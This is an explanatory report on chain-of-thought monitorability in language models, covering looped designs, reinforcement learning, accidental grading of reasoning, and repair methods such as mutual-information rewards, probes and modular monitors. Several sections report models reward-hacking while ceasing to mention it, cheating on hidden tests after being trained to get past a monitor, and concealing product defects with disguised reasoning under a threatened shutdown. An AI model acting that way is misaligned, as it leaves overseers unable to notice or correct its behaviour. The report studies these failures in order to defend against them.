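A better test would start with a looped and an ordinary model trained on the same data. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained such models to measure how looping affects performance. It compared a four-loop model trained on 310 billion tokens with two ordinary models trained on the same data. One has the same number of parameters as the looped model, 1.4 billion. The other has 3.9 billion and takes about as much compute to run as the looped model does at three loops. The paper also converted existing Qwen models into looped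 ones and continued training the looped and ordinary versions on the same data.

Researchers could give every model in such a set the same reasoning training and then run the monitoring tests. Comparing the looped model with the ordinary model that has the same number of parameters would show what loops add to a given design. Comparing it with the larger ordinary model would show whether developers could get a more monitorable model by removing loops while using the same amount of compute to run it. If both ordinary models wrote out more of their reasoning than the looped one at similar task scores, the architecture explanation would have much stronger support than it has from the Ouro results. If the larger ordinary model wrote as little as the looped one, removing loops would be a poor remedy, as Raschka's argument implies. The models would still be small, but the comparison would no longer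 depend on running one of them at a depth not used in its training.

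## Experiments across the stages of training

OpenAI can change one thing at a time in its own frontier models, while outside researchers have so far done this only with small open models. In a study published on 10 November 2026, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found that better pretraining and some architecture changes raise no-CoT capability, while RL and model-generated data can raise controllability. According to Инк, they examined training changes from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

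In their summary, the researchers give the direction of each effect but not its size, and they don't name the architecture changes. If the effects divide this way, developers may need one remedy for the reasoning that models no longer have to write and another for models' growing control over what they write.

Neither proxy measures a model's habit of writing down more than it needs to, and Astra's CoTs are shorter both because this habit is weaker and because the model needs to write less. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes a loss of monitorability possible than about how much of Astra's loss each change caused.

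### Better prediction and the need to write

The study measures the quality of a base model by its perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts held-out text. Researchers usually report the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(sum of log p over all tokens) / (number of tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%.

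It makes sense that a model that predicts text better would need to write out less of its reasoning. Suppose a textbook asks for 17 × 23 and prints the answer, 391, without any working. To predict those digits, a model has to do the multiplication between one token and the next. Human writing is full of conclusions given without the working. A model that can do more of the missing steps internally will have lower perplexity and less need for a scratchpad.

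The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was huge. This fits the earlier suggestion that Astra's no-CoT capability suddenly caught up because of pretraining rather than loops.

The timing doesn't fit perfectly, however, because the improvement began with GPT-5.3, several releases before GPT-5.6 Sol, but no-CoT capability jumped only with Astra. If perplexity dropped a lot between Sol and Astra, pretraining would be a good explanation for the jump. A small drop would suggest that the design played a larger role, but wouldn't prove it, since Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

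The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact of measurement. As thezvi notes, models that divide text into tokens differently get different scores, and OpenAI changed its tokenization method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the curve. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data.

### Whether loops do more than improve prediction

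The summary of the November study lists perplexity and architecture as separate influences on no-CoT capability. They may overlap, because a design change that improves a model's predictions also lowers its perplexity. To find out whether loops have an effect of their own, researchers could fit a line to looped and unlooped models together:

no-CoT capability = a − b × (log-perplexity) + c × (1 if looped, 0 if not)

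If c is zero, both kinds of model fall on the same line, and loops help only by improving prediction. If c is positive, looped models can do more without writing out their reasoning than their perplexity would predict.

For example, suppose three unlooped models have log-perplexities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 and no-CoT time horizons of 2, 4 and 8 minutes. The horizon doubles with each 0.05 drop, so the line predicts 16 minutes at 0.80. A looped model with a log-perplexity of 0.80 and a horizon of 16 minutes is on the line. If its horizon is 32 minutes, better prediction can't account for the doubling from 16 to 32.

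Whether reversal would improve monitorability depends on c. If c is zero, an ordinary model trained to the same perplexity as a looped one would need to write out just as little of its reasoning, so a developer who gave up loops would pay for extra pretraining without gaining any monitorability. If c is positive, the ordinary model would predict text equally well but have to write out more of its reasoning. The developer would still need to check that the two models perform equally well when both can write.

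There is some reason to expect a positive value. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, and most tokens probably take few dependent steps to predict. Depth should help most with the rest. A looped model and an ordinary one could therefore have the same perplexity even though the looped model is better at the predictions that need long chains of reasoning.

Pachocki and the other researchers report that some architecture changes improve no-CoT reasoning. This finding is compatible with either value, and even with the earlier claim by Korbak, one of the researchers, that intelligence and not architecture made Astra harder to monitor. Both the finding and the claim could be true if the new design works mainly by making the model a better predictor.

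Outsiders could run a small version of this test. The looped and ordinary models from *Closing the Loop* learned from the same data, so differences in tokens or training text would not distort their perplexities. Models of that size can do little without writing out their reasoning, but testing them on short reasoning problems might still show whether the looped ones fall above the line.

### Two opposite results on reinforcement learning

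The finding that RL can raise controllability appears to contradict what OpenAI reported eight months earlier, in March 2026. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 controllability tasks. The instructions include using only lowercase letters and adding a given word to every sentence, and the problems range from exam questions to tool use and software repairs.

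Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the models tested as five from OpenAI, three Claude models from Anthropic and five open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1. OpenAI reports scores of 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models on following instructions about their reasoning. The Decoder reports a higher maximum, 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, perhaps because OpenAI did not count that older model as current. The same models followed such instructions in 37.8% to 69.3% of cases when the instructions applied to their final answers, so they generally understood what the testers wanted.

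Larger open-weight models controlled their CoTs somewhat better, though the advantage tapered off at the largest sizes. Longer reasoning made control harder. During RL on mathematics, the CoT controllability of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fell more than tenfold.

OpenAI also tried to raise the scores. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them helped slightly. An automated search for better prompts helped on the instructions used in the search but much less on new ones, such as leaving out the spaces between words. OpenAI called the low scores good news but acknowledged that it did not know why they were low or whether they would stay low. Six months later, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases at moderate CoT lengths, and its controllability had risen during RL.

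The November finding is only that RL *can* raise controllability, so both results may be right. One likely reason for the difference is the content of the training. OLMo's RL rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and did not encourage the model to follow instructions about how to write. A frontier model's RL covers a much wider range of work, including the messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, as Pachocki noted in his essay. Learning to follow instructions about those messages may also make a model better at following instructions about its CoT.

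CoT length could explain part of OLMo's fall, since RL on mathematics often lengthens models' reasoning. It can't explain the rise in Astra, because OpenAI compared Astra with earlier models at similar CoT lengths.

The models also differ in how much they need the scratch pad. A small model that tries to solve a hard problem while following an odd rule about how it writes its reasoning may be able to do only one of the two, and RL rewards it only for solving the problem. Astra can solve many problems without writing out any reasoning, so following the rule interferes little with solving them. If this is the main difference, the same RL could reduce controllability in a weak model and increase it in a strong one, and neither training nor capability would be a complete explanation on its own.

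Two experiments would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could train a small model on the broad mixture of tasks that a frontier model gets, and separately train a strong model with RL on mathematics alone. If the content of the training matters most, controllability should rise in the small model and fall in the strong one. If the need for a scratch pad matters most, the opposite should happen.

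Google may have had a model with high controllability before OpenAI did. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) wrote in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before CoT-Control existed, controlled its CoT better than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models did better than OpenAI's. This is a forum comment, not a controlled study. But nobody has reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro uses loops, so Cheng's claim supports OpenAI's view that high controllability has a cause other than loops.

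OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, because it is less certain then that the model is aligned. If RL gives the model more control over its CoT, monitoring could weaken just when the company relies on it most. Developers would miss this if they tested controllability only on the finished model.

### When reinforcement learning raises monitorability

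Some researchers have measured how RL changes monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026), Zidi Xiong, Shan Chen and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University rewarded Qwen3-4B and the small DeepSeek model only for correct answers and the right format. Most of their tests planted a hint in the prompt and asked a monitor whether the hint had influenced the model.

The table shows how much g-mean² changed with different training data, averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

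| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |

On average, RL that ignored the CoT made it easier to monitor, at least at first. But when Qwen3-4B trained on science, its monitorability fell slightly on science questions and considerably on code and on a test of sandbagging.

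The early gains are probably smaller than they look. Xiong and colleagues compared each starting score with the best score in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the first even if nothing has changed. They measured the later gains from that peak, which biases them downwards. The differences between kinds of training data are more informative, because the same bias affects every row.

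Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. After 600 steps on the other kinds of data and another 600 on instruction-following, Qwen3-4B reached a peak of 0.639, compared with 0.542 without instruction-following. The DeepSeek model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420. Some of the improvement could come from the extra training, since the models without instruction-following trained for only 800 steps. In the DeepSeek model, instruction-following data alone gave a peak of 0.388, so it seems to work best combined with other data.

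These results make controllability harder to use as a warning sign. If instruction-following training also teaches models to control their CoTs, as the contrast between OLMo and Astra suggests it might, the same data could make a model more open by default and better at hiding its reasoning on request. A developer who removed the data to reduce controllability might lose monitorability too.

Xiong and colleagues found that the gains were associated with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not find that the models' answers came to depend more on the written reasoning. Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that pays more attention to the prompt is more likely to mention the hint. It would not necessarily become more open about intentions of its own that are not in the prompt, which are the kind that worry overseers most.

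Two further results make it doubtful that frontier developers get the same benefit. Training that allowed longer responses tended to reduce the gains in monitorability even when it improved performance, and training on very hard problems produced hardly any gains. Frontier RL involves many long responses and very hard problems. Guan and colleagues found that large-scale RL at OpenAI did not materially reduce monitorability, which fits these results better than it fits a steady improvement or a steady decline.

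The effect of RL on the CoT depends on the training data, and probably also on the model, so the evidence so far doesn't support a simple claim that RL damages the CoT. This is fairly good news for reversal, because a developer can change its training data without giving up a design that makes the model more capable.

### Rewards that depend on the chain of thought

The clearest damage occurs when the reward depends on what the model writes in its CoT. Google measured this in a small training run that was not part of any product, according to a passage Cheng quotes from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. The run involved reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

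Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the run, while words about hacking in its CoT became 61% less frequent. About 11.2% of its hacks went unmentioned at the start, compared with about 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where Google hid the model's thoughts from the grading, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

A monitor that relied on the CoT could have drawn the wrong conclusion from this run. If total hacks had risen by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and hacks the model wrote about would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only the hacks mentioned in the CoT would have concluded that hacking had fallen by 10%, when it had actually risen.

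The comparison between the two runs is some of the best evidence for the training explanation, because changing what the grader could see appears to have caused the silence. It shows that training can reduce monitorability without any change in design, but this may not be what happened to Astra, since OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra's CoT.

OpenAI had, however, made this mistake with several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Instant and two smaller ones. In part of their RL, the graders, which are language models that score each attempt, could see the CoT as well as the rest of the record. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built an automatic detector for such cases and ran it on past training. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to keep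 graders from seeing CoTs because it expects enough pressure of this kind to damage monitorability.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to outside researchers, who assessed the findings in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review describes two main pieces of evidence: seeing the CoT made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same monitorability, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

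Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident had raised. The remaining concern is about rare behaviour that an average score would miss. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked down only the attempts that did so, it would mark down 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts, a tenth of the figure in the review. The model might still learn to stop mentioning such wishes while its general monitorability stayed the same.

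Such a small share can still be a lot of training. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run may have used ten trillion tokens, in which case 1.5 in 100,000 would be 150 million tokens. OpenAI tested how much pressure it takes to change a CoT, and nearly all of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model. OpenAI found no substantial change in the properties it examined, such as how confident the CoT sounded. But a model may learn to suppress an occasional remark about its goals much faster than it changes its general tone.

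Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed concerning remarks of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, the model would probably still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, so a monitor watching for dangerous actions could work about as well as before. But researchers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

Google's and OpenAI's results may differ because the pressure differed in strength. In Google's run, it was strong enough to change what the model wrote, while the CoT seems to have had little effect on the scores OpenAI's graders gave. Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing CoTs in 8% of RL episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That share alone doesn't show how much harm the exposure did, which also depends on how much the CoT changed the scores.

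The accident probably did not directly cause Astra's high controllability. It did not affect GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Thinking, which was released after the affected models, still had very little control over its CoT.

### What models learn from earlier models

Developers also train new models on the outputs of earlier ones, as OpenAI sometimes does in fine-tuning, and this could pass on problems after the original cause has gone. Redwood Research warns that a new model may inherit a hard-to-monitor CoT this way, and that the developer may struggle to trace the problem to its source. It considers this and the spillover from training on answers plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading, and advises critics not to focus too heavily on the grading.

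One reader of the review suggested that even training on CoTs from a perfectly monitorable model could do harm, because it might teach the new model that its reasoning should look nice. The reader was unsure how much this matters in practice, since a model trained without such examples might write its CoT in the style of ordinary answers.

Pachocki and colleagues found that model-generated data can increase controllability, which suggests another possible mechanism. In CoT-Control, models had far more control over their answers than over their reasoning. A model trained on many CoTs may learn to write them like any other kind of document, and so gain as much control over them as over its answers. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a base model, one with CoTs in its data and one without, and then give both the same RL.

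If inheritance from earlier models is important, reversal will take more than a single change to RL. A developer could fix the rewards for its next model and still pass on the old behaviour through the training data. It would also have to filter that data or generate it with a more monitorable model.

### How much weight OpenAI's own experiments can bear

OpenAI can test a model at different points in its training and knows what changed between them, so it can get stronger evidence about causes than any comparison of finished models.

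But the November study measures only proxies. The researchers' forecast that models will become harder to monitor as they scale is plausible, but it assumes that greater control over the CoT helps models get past monitors, and in some of OpenAI's own trials it did not.

The company also has an interest in the outcome, though not every result favours it. The finding that some architecture changes raise no-CoT capability fits poorly with OpenAI's defence of Astra's design, which makes it more credible than a result that cleared the design completely. The forecast is harder to judge, because it is an unwelcome admission for a company that relies on CoT monitoring but also makes Astra's decline look like a normal consequence of progress.

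Staff may also be less willing to publish unwelcome results after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak, around the start of October. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, but they dispute its account. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had raised concerns about OpenAI giving its models a new capacity to conceal their thinking, and argues that remaining employees have good reason to doubt the company's assurances that they can speak freely. The dispute makes independent checks of the November results more valuable, though it doesn't show that those results are wrong.

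Redwood Research's review of the accidental grading shows how much such checks depend on the developer's cooperation. Redwood Research at first struggled to evaluate key claims because the draft lacked crucial information, most of which OpenAI added on request. OpenAI did not disclose how much RL it had used, which is commercially sensitive and, according to Redwood Research, the most important missing fact. Redwood Research found the evidence reasonable if readers trust OpenAI not to have left out anything unfavourable, but not convincing if they assume it selected what to report.

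Outsiders can replicate part of the work. Guan and colleagues released most of their test datasets and the code for g-mean² in April 2026, so anyone can measure the monitorability of a model whose CoT they can read. Outsiders can also train open models with different kinds of RL, as Xiong and colleagues did, and add controllability tests at each stage. But they can't repeat OpenAI's training of Astra. To study it, an independent evaluator would need OpenAI to share the intermediate versions of the model, their perplexities and a record of what changed between them.

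## Attempts to restore monitorability

When a model becomes hard to monitor, its developer can try to make it write down more of its reasoning, or can look for the missing information elsewhere, such as in the model's activations. Either approach may help an overseer catch misbehaviour. But written reasoning also lets a reader notice problems that nobody thought to look for, so it matters whether a remedy restores that reasoning or replaces it with another signal.

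### Rewarding an informative chain of thought

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker, Christos Louizos and David Krueger, describes an attempt to restore the monitorability of the CoT with an extra stage of training. Earlier researchers used the obvious method, rewarding a model whenever a monitor judges its CoT correctly, and got limited and inconsistent gains. This method also requires developers to decide in advance what the monitor should look for, and the model may learn to satisfy that particular monitor.

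Anwar and colleagues reward a CoT for making the output that follows it easier to predict, whatever that output is. Their method uses neither a monitor nor labelled examples of bad behaviour. They try to raise the mutual information between the CoT and the output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a model solves a coding problem honestly half the time and cheats the other half. If its CoTs look the same in both cases, the mutual information is zero. If one kind of CoT always comes before cheating and another always comes before honest work, it is one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question.

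To estimate this, the researchers have the model write several CoTs for the same prompt, with an output after each. They then calculate how likely the model would have been to produce each output if it had written one of the other CoTs instead:

reward(i) = [log p(output i after CoT i) − log(average over all k of p(output i after CoT k))] / (tokens in output i)

For example, a one-token answer might have a probability of 80% after its own CoT and 20% after each of three others. The average across all four is 35%, so the reward is log(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability were 80% after all four CoTs, the reward would be zero, because the answer would not depend on which one the model had written.

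A model could earn this reward by using a private code. For example, it might write "Let me check the edge cases" whenever it is about to cheat, which would make the output predictable without helping a human reader. The researchers therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of CoTs, so that further improvement must come from the rest.

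Some of the same researchers had earlier used mutual information during ordinary RL to stop monitorability from falling (*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, 2026). The new work is about whether training can restore monitorability after it has fallen.

### Repairing a compressed chain of thought

The researchers first damaged GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by penalising long responses while it answered graduate-level science questions. A language model then rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage (whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. These are the results on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

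| Version of the model | Median CoT length | Monitorability score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 tokens | 3.79 | 50.4% |
| After 100 steps of compression | 367 tokens | 3.62 | 46.5% |
| After 200 steps of compression | 261 tokens | 3.48 | 44.3% |
| After 200 steps of compression and the repair | 384 tokens | 3.66 | 46.6% |

The repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it recovered 24% and kept 73% of the reduction.

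The repaired model has almost the same CoT length, monitorability and accuracy as the model that had only 100 steps of compression, and the same is roughly true on the other two test sets. A developer could have got much the same result by stopping the compression earlier. When the researchers started the repair from the lightly compressed model, the gain on GPQA was larger than the extra length would suggest, but the gain on AIME was smaller.

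The repair itself reduced accuracy little or not at all. On AIME, compression had cut the share of correct answers from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the repair raised it to 64.2%, so most of the lost capability was not recovered.

Compression also made the model better at controlling its CoT. After an adjustment for length, the model followed instructions about its reasoning in 6.1% of cases, up from 3.2% before compression. The repaired versions scored between 6.0% and 7.0%. Training can therefore recover some missing reasoning without removing the extra control that the model gained from compression.

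### Repairing a model that learned to hide

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on simple programming problems. They rewarded it for passing the visible tests and for getting past a CoT monitor. It ended up cheating on 86.3% of new problems, meaning its code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating.

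After the repair, the model cheated on 26.6% of problems. The monitor caught only 37.4% of these cases and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other runs. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all runs to 17%. Multiplying the average true positive and true negative rates gives a g-mean² of roughly 0.36, up from 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss.

The penalty on private codes also protected the model's ability to do the task. The model properly solved 48.6% of the problems with the penalty, but only 20.7% without it. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%) but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other runs.

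Much of the improvement came from the repaired model cheating less. When the old, cheating model wrote code from the repaired model's CoTs, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own. The repaired model had mostly learned to write reasoning that leads to honest code, rather than to be open about cheating.

The last kind of damage came from training on synthetic documents. The researchers followed a method published in March 2026, which trains GPT-OSS-120B on documents about a fictional company whose support agent conceals product defects. Other documents describe a monitor that reads the agent's CoT, and a threat to shut the agent down if the monitor finds signs of concealment. None of the documents contains an example of disguised reasoning, and the training does not reward or penalise the CoT. The model still learned to keep denying defects while making its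 intentions harder to see.

After this fine-tuning, the model denied a real defect 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. The repair cut denials to 24.5% and raised the share caught to 93.1%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% to under 2% of cases with a defect. This was the strongest of the three recoveries, but it was not stable. The average denial rate had fallen to 14.1% after 500 steps but rose again by step 700, with wide differences between runs.

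The same documents did not cause this kind of damage in every model. Qwen3-32B learned to deny the defects but not to disguise its reasoning, and Llama-70B did not learn to deny them.

### Improving models that nobody had damaged

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model without damaging it first. They tested whether a monitor could predict an unsafe response from part of the CoT. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing would score 50%. The CoT monitor is the stronger of the two they used.

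| Test set | Unsafe responses | CoT monitor | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

SORRY-Bench is the most useful comparison because the model behaved about as badly after the training as before, yet its CoT became easier to interpret. This suggests that the method can make CoT easier to interpret even when it doesn't improve behaviour.

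The drawback is longer CoTs. In the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B, the median CoT on GPQA grew by 44%, while the monitorability score rose only from 3.79 to 3.84. Accuracy fell by less than a point on GPQA and rose by about three points on AIME. In the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, CoTs roughly doubled in length within 50 steps and then kept growing. The researchers chose to report step 50 after seeing this growth.

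Much of the added text may not influence the answer. Anwar and colleagues cut CoTs off at successive points and checked whether the next stretch of reasoning changed the probability of the model's eventual answer by more than ten percentage points. On GPQA, only 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's CoTs contained such a stretch before the training, and 45.5% did afterward. With 198 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

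### Whether the method would work on Astra

The experiments include no looped model and no model that can do nearly as much as Astra without writing out its reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B clearly needed its CoT, since its AIME score fell 19 points when training shortened the CoT. The results therefore show that developers can undo some of the damage that training does, but they provide no direct evidence about added depth or about a model that no longer needs a CoT.

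The reward formula suggests that such a model would be harder to repair. If Astra left all its CoTs for a prompt empty, each output would be equally likely after any of them. Every reward would then be zero, and the training would have nothing to reinforce. The method needs the model to write something informative in at least some attempts.

The penalty on private codes might also make monitorability harder to restore. If a model reaches the same answer whatever it writes, its CoT can become more informative only if the answer starts to depend on the text, and the penalty discourages that change.

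However, a model can follow a plan it has written down even if it didn't need to write it. Training might therefore teach Astra to announce what it is about to do. In most of Anwar and colleagues' printed examples, the repaired CoT ends by stating the final answer. An announcement would warn a monitor in time to block a harmful act. But Astra would write it only out of habit, without needing it in order to act, and in one test Astra wrote much less after OpenAI mentioned a monitor. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their gains would survive further training or pressure to evade monitoring.

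Watts and Sokol are sceptical of training models to write legible CoTs in general. They warn that any pressure on the CoT can teach a model to disguise it, and they doubt that such training can do much about reasoning a model no longer needs to write down. The new method uses no monitor feedback, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. This partly answers the first objection but not the second.

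### Preventing the loss, or forcing the model to write

Developers may do better to avoid the damage than to repair it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examines training in which the grader sees only the answer. Korbak and colleagues had already warned about spillover from answers to the CoT. The paper identifies a second mechanism, in which a harmless-looking CoT makes a harmless answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the CoT's harmless appearance.

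The paper introduces a countermeasure for each mechanism and reports that they combine monitorability and task performance better than regular training does. The countermeasures keep the written reasoning and need not reduce capability, but they address only monitorability lost through training.

In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia propose reducing the hidden computation a model does between tokens. They would teach a trained model to stop its pass through the layers early when the next token is easy to predict. The model should then have to write out more of its reasoning.

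For example, a 48-layer model needs at least three written tokens for a chain of reasoning that takes 192 layers. If it stopped every pass at layer 24, it would need seven. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the model would keep its full depth for the hard tokens, where it presumably does much of its reasoning.

A shallower pass could, in principle, offset both added loops and greater skill, because it leaves less room for either to replace written reasoning. The model would write more tokens, though some of them would take less compute to produce. Nobody yet knows how much capability the model would lose. Karthik and colleagues published the idea as a proposal and were looking for collaborators to develop it.

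### Recovering reasoning that the model never writes

Monitors can also work without the CoT. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested this in an extreme case, using models that do their intermediate reasoning entirely in numerical states, known as latent reasoning. The study used versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, trained to answer directly, write a CoT, or use latent reasoning.

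Latent reasoning models feed the final layer's hidden state back into the first layer in place of a written token. CODI learns to do this by imitating its own written reasoning. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each state back into the written step it represents. These models pose a monitoring problem similar to that of looped models, though they are not looped themselves.

The table gives the accuracy of each version on school mathematics (GSM8k) and on common-sense questions (ECQA).

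| How the model reasons | Mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Writes a CoT | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Latent reasoning, CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Latent reasoning, SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |

The models needed intermediate reasoning for the mathematics but not for the common-sense questions, where the version that answered directly did best. The two tasks therefore show how well monitors perform both when the task requires reasoning and when it doesn't.

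The researchers further trained the models to use hints, which were sentences added to the prompt in which the user suggests the correct answer. They then tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had relied on a hint. After this training, CODI got 94.5% of the mathematics problems right with a hint and 54.4% without one, so about 42% of its correct answers with a hint depended on it. A correct answer alone is weak evidence that the model used the hint, because the model might have found the answer anyway.

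A probe on the activations at the final answer was the most consistent monitor across both tasks and all the kinds of reasoning. On mathematics, a monitor that read the CoT could match the probe, because the arithmetic in the CoT often did not lead to the model's answer. On common-sense questions, the CoT was less useful to a monitor because a plausible explanation can support almost any answer.

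Ferreira and colleagues also translated the latent states into text, both with SIM-CoT's decoder and with a simpler technique that runs each state through the model's output layer to find the closest tokens. Monitors trained on these translations made up for the missing CoT on mathematics but not on the common-sense questions. On questions from other datasets, monitoring still worked well for mathematics but got worse for question answering.

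The paper concludes that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote its reasoning down. This is encouraging for probes, which would work the same way whether a chain of thought had shrunk because of loops, greater capability or training. Probes also take little compute to run, but they need access to activations, which outsiders rarely have for frontier models.

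Training a probe also requires examples of what it should detect. The researchers could label every answer because they had run the same question without the hint. Developers have no such labels for misbehaviour they have not yet imagined. A probe replaces the CoT with a score for one property, whereas reading the CoT can reveal something nobody was looking for.

The experiments may also overstate how well translation works. Both latent models had learned their hidden steps from written ones, so their states had a natural counterpart in words. A looped model with ordinary training has no such counterpart for the computation inside its loops. Chen and colleagues found that probes on Ouro gradually got worse as the number of loops grew, which suggests that deeper models might be harder to translate too.

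### Probes in use at OpenAI

OpenAI already uses probes alongside its CoT monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system, tested on the Hugging Face incident, in which probes screen the traffic before a reviewer model reads it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. It therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag.

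That sample is a sensible precaution against recurring problems. If a behaviour occurred in 50 separate pieces of traffic and the probes missed all of them, there would be a 92% chance that at least one reached the reviewer. A single serious act that the probes missed would have only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. The reviewer also relies partly on the CoT, so even with the probes, OpenAI still needs a model that writes down its reasoning.

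Other developers have used probes more narrowly, to detect users who misuse a model, for example to get help with weapons or hacking. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that run probes first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Neither system deals with a misaligned model or one that learns during RL to evade the probes.

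### Building models with labelled compartments

Watts and Sokol, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, want developers to build a new signal into the model. Their proposal uses the mixture-of-experts design, in which a small network called a router chooses which parts of the model, or experts, process each token. The experts' specialities normally emerge during training. Watts and Sokol would have developers assign them instead, so that particular experts handle virology, hacking, deception or long-term planning.

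A general-purpose "commander" would process each token first and could send it to a general module or to one or more specialist modules. A final "interpreter" would process the results. The monitor would watch the router's choices at every stage. Heavy use of the virology module, for example, might call for a closer look. The authors are most concerned about combinations, such as the virology module being used together with the modules for deception and evading detection. The developer could respond by switching off the dangerous module, restricting the model's tools or handing the task to a weaker model.

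For this to work, each skill has to stay in its own module. Developers would label the training data by skill, direct each kind of data to the matching module and limit how much the other modules learn from it. Watts and Sokol argue that a model could not then hide its use of a skill without losing much of that skill. But if enough knowledge of virology leaked into the general module, the model could use it without the monitor detecting it.

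Other researchers have already developed parts of this approach. They have confined skills to removable modules, mainly so that developers can delete them, and have used routing in ordinary mixture-of-experts models to detect or steer harmful behaviour. The combination remains untested. Watts and Sokol propose experiments to test it, and they name leakage, lost capability and limited testing at frontier scale as possible weaknesses. They expect the drawbacks to be tolerable. Monitoring might become cheaper, since they estimate that having a language model read CoTs costs up to 20% as much as running the monitored model in some cases.

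The signal would replace the CoT and would not depend on why the model had stopped writing out its reasoning, but it would be much coarser. A security engineer and an attacker need many of the same skills, and a model might use its deception experts to judge whether a web page is deceptive. Suppose one run in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags every dangerous run but also one in every 1,000 harmless runs. Only about one flag in 100 would be real, so people or other monitors would still have to find out what the model was doing.

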